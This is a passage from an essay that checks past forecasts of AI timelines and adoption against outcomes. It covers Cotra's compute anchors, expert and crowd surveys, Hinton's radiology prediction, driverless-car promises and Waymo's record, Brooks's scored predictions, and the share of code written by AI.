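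Yudkowsky attacked the method in an essay in December 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's total tells us very little about what an AI would need, which depends on an algorithm nobody knew. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. He also quoted a quip called Platt's law, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years from the day they are asked, and the 2050 forecast fit that pattern well. He thought general AI would probably arrive before 2050 but refused to name a year. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were useful for setting bounds on the date but not for pinpointing it.

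In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so mainly because she now thought that AI good enough to automate AI research would set off the transformation, a lower bar than before, and that training on very long tasks might not be necessary.

Parts of Cotra's model can already be checked. PaLM, trained in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, exceeded her lowest anchor without transforming the economy, but she had given that anchor little weight. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, which means a halving about every seven months. If he is right, her assumption would have made her date too late. Yudkowsky had said her date was too late, but he argued from the possibility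 of an unknown new algorithm and did not estimate how fast known ones would improve.

### Dates from surveys and crowds

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced the original sources. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive development in machine intelligence would come in 1978. He reasoned that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably match a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for only slightly more. By 1970 he had changed his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. If machines had not reached that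 level by 2022, at least 59% of respondents named too early a date.

Muehlhauser warns against treating early forecasts of general AI as a fair sample, since three small groups produced about 70% of one well-known collection, and several famous quotations are exaggerated or disputed. For example, Marvin Minsky denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that general AI would take three to eight years.

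AI Impacts has since asked much larger groups of machine-learning researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | 50% date | Event |
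|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | about 2050 | transformative AI |
| Cotra | 2022 | about 2040 | transformative AI |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2061 | machines better and cheaper at every task |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 2060 | the same |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 | the same |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | spring 2026 | 2050 | most panelists agree that general AI exists |
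| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | spring 2026 | 2047 | the same |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 | "weakly general" AI |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 | "general" AI |

The AI Impacts figures depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the same survey asked other respondents a nearly identical question, when machines could do every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the first group's. We can therefore learn very little from a difference of a few years between two surveys.

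Much of the gap between the expert panel and Metaculus comes from how they define general AI. The weaker Metaculus question requires a single system that passes a text-based Turing test, scores well on an updated set of Winograd sentences and on a university entrance exam, and learns an old Atari game. The stronger one adds a harder Turing test, programming problems and the assembly of a model car. The expert panel's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

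The panel's median date of 2050 is also conditional. It assumes that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that general AI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the cumulative probability is 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% puts the unconditional 50% date at about 2057, though combining the medians of two questions this way is only approximate.

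### What can be scored now

None of the modern dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether 2032 or 2050 is the better forecast. Forecasts of earlier milestones give some evidence. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to translate languages better than people by 2024 and to write high-school essays by 2026, and those dates were too late by a few years at most. They expected human-level AI 35 years after the essays, and their record on near milestones isn't enough to judge that interval.

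Forecasters who use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. Since 2020, however, most of the large revisions have been towards earlier dates. When the expert panel repeated a 2025 question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Cotra's 2026 review has the word "again" in its title. This pattern suggests forecasters were reacting too slowly, although a few years of faster progress than expected could produce it by chance, and Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways.

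Moving a forecast date later is weaker evidence of a mistake than Platt's law implies. Someone who believes that general AI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year will consistently put the median about 34 years ahead, without contradicting themselves. Evidence against that belief would be a run of arrivals or near-arrivals that a 2% chance makes unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in its 2022 tournament into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate. A reader therefore can't use the short-run record to choose between the optimists and the pessimists. Short-run skill may still be useful at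 long range, because nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right.

The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, which is hardly any evidence.

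## From test scores to use in the world

Most of the forecasts described so far were about what AI systems can do on tests or in games. Whether people use the systems also depends on customers, regulators, costs and the parts of the job that the tests don't cover. Radiology and driverless cars have the longest records, because prominent people made optimistic, dated forecasts about both in the 2010s.

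### Radiology

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, according to the fuller quotation in Inside Story. He argued that a network could learn from more experience than a doctor, The Decoder reports. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no pushback from the others on stage, including Sutton.

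Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was mechanism-informed, and it has held up fairly well as a claim about what software can do. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that radiologists now work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance. If that is true even just for common kinds of scan, Hinton's ten-year limit was about right and his five-year limit was too short.

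The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% after 2016, to 400. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, the supply of new ones would have run out in the early 2020s and made the present shortage much worse.

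People who explain why Hinton was wrong usually mention payment, liability and the other tasks in the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Nobody has settled who would be liable for a diagnosis that software missed. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and perform procedures, so Herpfer expects them to spend more time on those tasks when software reads more of the scans. Current tools also free up time for radiologists. Rad AI, for example, sells software that drafts the conclusions of a report and is meant to save close to an hour per shift. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that AI was making radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

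The payment rule comes close to Meehl's broken leg. Anyone could have looked it up, and a hospital that replaced its radiologists with software would have lost the income. The argument about other tasks is weaker as a forecast, because most people made it afterwards and it has no date. Herpfer himself says the job will survive only until AI can do all its tasks.

Neither argument gave reason to expect so much growth in demand. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because Americans were older and more of them had insurance, and partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce. A forecaster who ignored AI and assumed the number of radiologists would stay the same would have been off by only about 10%.

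### Driverless cars

Car and technology companies made many similar promises. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks copied a list of executives' forecasts from a website. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported that 18 of the 20 forecasts on his current list had come due and none of those had come true. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a million autonomous Tesla taxis would be on the road by the end of 2020. There were still none at the end of 2021, as Brooks (2022) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*.

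The technology behind these forecasts was real. Brooks had heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode along a Californian highway in a car from the project that became Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent. The executives were wrong to treat a good demonstration as nearly a product.

Brooks had explained his doubts in 2017 by pointing to unexpected consequences and to edge cases, situations too rare for engineers to have prepared for. If a car met a situation it couldn't handle once in 100,000 miles, a private owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience this about once in eight years. Waymo's fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would happen there more than five times a day.

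Waymo's own data cover 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 by early 2026, and the company operates in 15 American markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

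Self-driving cars still fail in rare situations. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, for the second time that year (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier failures, including cars entering flooded streets and passing school buses with their stop arms out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent confirmation requests to remote staff. The staff could not answer all the requests promptly, and the waiting cars blocked intersections.

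Sceptics who pointed to rare cases were therefore right about the problem, and the executives' missed dates are good evidence for their view. But the same reasoning made some of them too pessimistic about when a useful service would arrive. Waymo did not have to solve every rare case because it chose its cities, mapped them, ran taxis that it could recall to a depot and employed people to help cars that got stuck.

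Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) also made a forecast, describing the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In February its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that it would pass a million paid rides, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Extrapolating past ridership gives quite different dates depending on the period used. Weekly rides grew fivefold in the eleven months to April 2025, and at that rate would have reached a million in about February 2026. They then took most of another year to double, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports, and at that rate would reach a million in early 2027.

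The later rate looks closer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, Waymo's busiest month there. At that level, Waymo would need about 640,000 rides a week elsewhere to reach a million, more than the last total it reported for the whole country. Its cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, so even fast growth in rides may not soon make the service profitable.

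### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows some of the predictions about cars and AI.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed pick-up points in a major US city | No earlier than 2021 | Correct by his count |
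| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere, in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote staff |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo is in 15 markets |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | None seen |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | None seen |
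| "Next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | He counts language models, in 2023 |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Too optimistic, he says |

His latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, dates from the summer of 2026. He settled seven predictions ahead of their dates, judging himself right on six and too optimistic on one about space tourism. That left 19 open.

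The form of Brooks's predictions helps him, because a "no earlier than" forecast is correct as long as the event hasn't happened, whatever the reason. In 2022, he asked whether he deserved any credit for correctly predicting that dedicated freeway lanes for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves would not arrive early. He still thought both were feasible, but nobody was working on them.

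The grading also depends on what counts as driverless. Brooks does not count Waymo's San Francisco service as a failure of his 2032 date, because people intervene remotely and nobody promised that kind of service in 2017. That is a fair reading of the promises, but on a strict definition his prediction could never fail as long as companies kept a few remote staff, however rarely the cars needed them. The 2032 date was also a poor guide for a passenger in 2018 who wanted to know when a car with an empty driver's seat would pick her up.

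He relaxed the definition for the prediction about 50 cities and still settled it early, reasoning that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a year. By November it was in 15 markets, and tripling again would bring it to 45. His date will probably still hold, especially after the freeway ban, but by a much smaller margin than he expected.

His forecasts about robots have been his most accurate. Robots still lack most of the abilities he thought were distant, and he says progress has been slower than he expected. His reasons are that a robot helping someone out of bed must sense and control forces on a fragile body, and that a walking robot that loses power may fall on the person beside it. He thinks current training methods ignore or cancel out these physical effects. He has sold thousands of robots to factories, so he knows how far a laboratory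 demonstration is from a working machine.

Brooks did worse on language models. In January 2022, when transformers were one candidate for the next big thing he had predicted, he wrote that there was "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine" in them. ChatGPT came out that November. He now gives himself credit because a big new thing arrived in 2023 and rested on a paper from 2017, as he had said it would. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and he wrote in 2022 that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if only derivatives of deep learning turned up. Language models are such derivatives, so by his own standard he should have given himself the bad grade.

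In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner" (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). It had not come by late 2026. Two years after that warning he acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, which he called a high-impact but narrow use.

The comparison is informative because Brooks was sceptical about cars, robots and language models alike. His sceptical forecasts were most accurate where he could name the physical obstacle.

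### Two larger collections

Brooks is one person, and he chose his own questions, but two larger collections give some idea of whether the difference between text and robots holds more generally.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, published by AI Impacts, graded the machine-learning researchers' forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. The survey had asked them how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore checked which tasks AI systems had publicly achieved about five and a half years later, allowing one more year for a laboratory to build the system. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 tasks to be feasible by then and judged that 10 were, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. Progress was faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and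 robotics.

Levermore gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. He then shifted all the dates to see whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.19 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 or 0.27 |
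| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

(His summary and his detailed list give the two figures for the 1.5-fold shifts in opposite order.)

The shuffled version did much worse, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. Their advantage over a simple baseline was smaller. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored about 0.21, and the researchers' skill relative to that is only about 0.1. That baseline uses hindsight, though, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down probably made the researchers' score a little worse than it should be.

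The survey asked only about feasibility, so the gap between fast progress on tests and slow use doesn't fully explain the pattern in Levermore's results. Robots lagged in the laboratory too. The slower progress in games is harder to explain, because games are easy to score and simulate. Laboratories may have lost interest in games after AlphaGo and moved people to language. Under the survey's definition, respondents had to ignore whether anyone would choose to do a task, but Levermore could only count tasks that somebody had done.

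The other collection comes from Metaculus, where Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but this difference could be due to chance.

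The pooled forecasts showed no bias because the crowd was too cautious about one kind of question and too bold about others, and these errors offset one another. The crowd was not very accurate on any of these kinds of question. About 70% of its forecasts beat a guess that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range, and its average score was well below its average for all numerical questions on the site.

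The author seems right to doubt that the tournament's results show AI doing well on tests but being slow to matter in the world. The results are often read that way, and the author first offers the same reading. One of the computing questions was about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. No category measured how many people used AI or what they paid for it, and most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

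### Trends for tests, mechanisms for use?

These cases suggest trusting trend lines to forecast benchmark scores and arguments about mechanism to forecast real-world use. That rule would have helped anyone who believed Hinton or the car executives. Brooks gives a general version of it in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer still, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of use at scale. His example for software is Linux, which developers started in 1991 and Microsoft adopted only in 2012.

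AI companies' revenue is the clearest exception. In 2025, only three years after ChatGPT, it grew much faster than AI Digest's respondents expected, and a forecaster who relied on Brooks's 20 years would have been further off than they were. Extending the trend in the companies' own past revenue gave a closer forecast. That method extrapolates from use, whereas Hinton and the car executives predicted use from what the systems could do, and the rule does not distinguish between these methods. Past revenue already reflects customers' caution, regulators' delays and whatever else slows adoption, so a forecaster who extends it does not need to list the obstacles.

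But a trend in use can break when a regulator intervenes, as happened with Waymo's freeway service, and a new product has no past use to extrapolate from.

Forecasts of AI-written code are a less clear-cut case. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That was still short of the forecast after fourteen months, at a company that makes coding models and has every reason to use them. The forecast was presumably further off for code in general.

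Yet the forecast was wrong by months rather than decades. The share rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months, which is very fast for any change in how professionals work. A sceptic who expected it to stay near its early-2025 level would have been wrong by over 75 percentage points. Amodei had good reason to think that AI-written code would spread more quickly than radiology software. A programmer can test a change before using it, usually needs no regulator's permission and can undo a mistake, so the obstacles that delayed the other two forecasts were mostly absent. Reasonably careful reasoning about mechanism would have supported the direction of his forecast.

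The share of code written by AI may not show how much finished software AI adds. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Deciding what to build, reviewing it and finding users still take time. Herpfer makes the same argument about radiologists, but this study is more useful here because the researchers measured the gap between one task and the final product.

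The forecasts in the yearly *State of AI Report* also give the rule little support. State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions, with half credit for partial hits, and scores them at 75% on adoption, products and company behaviour and 63% on research. The first group had only ten forecasts, so the difference amounts to about one forecast, but the predictions about companies did no worse than those about research. Predictions about investment and geopolitics did much worse, at 38% each, and the report says its misses were more often about timing than direction.

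Business surveys in 2026 show steady growth in AI use and much less change in results. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Extending the Census trend suggests that about 28% of firms will be using AI a year after the latest reading, an estimate that forecasters could not have derived from the rapid rise in test scores over the same months.
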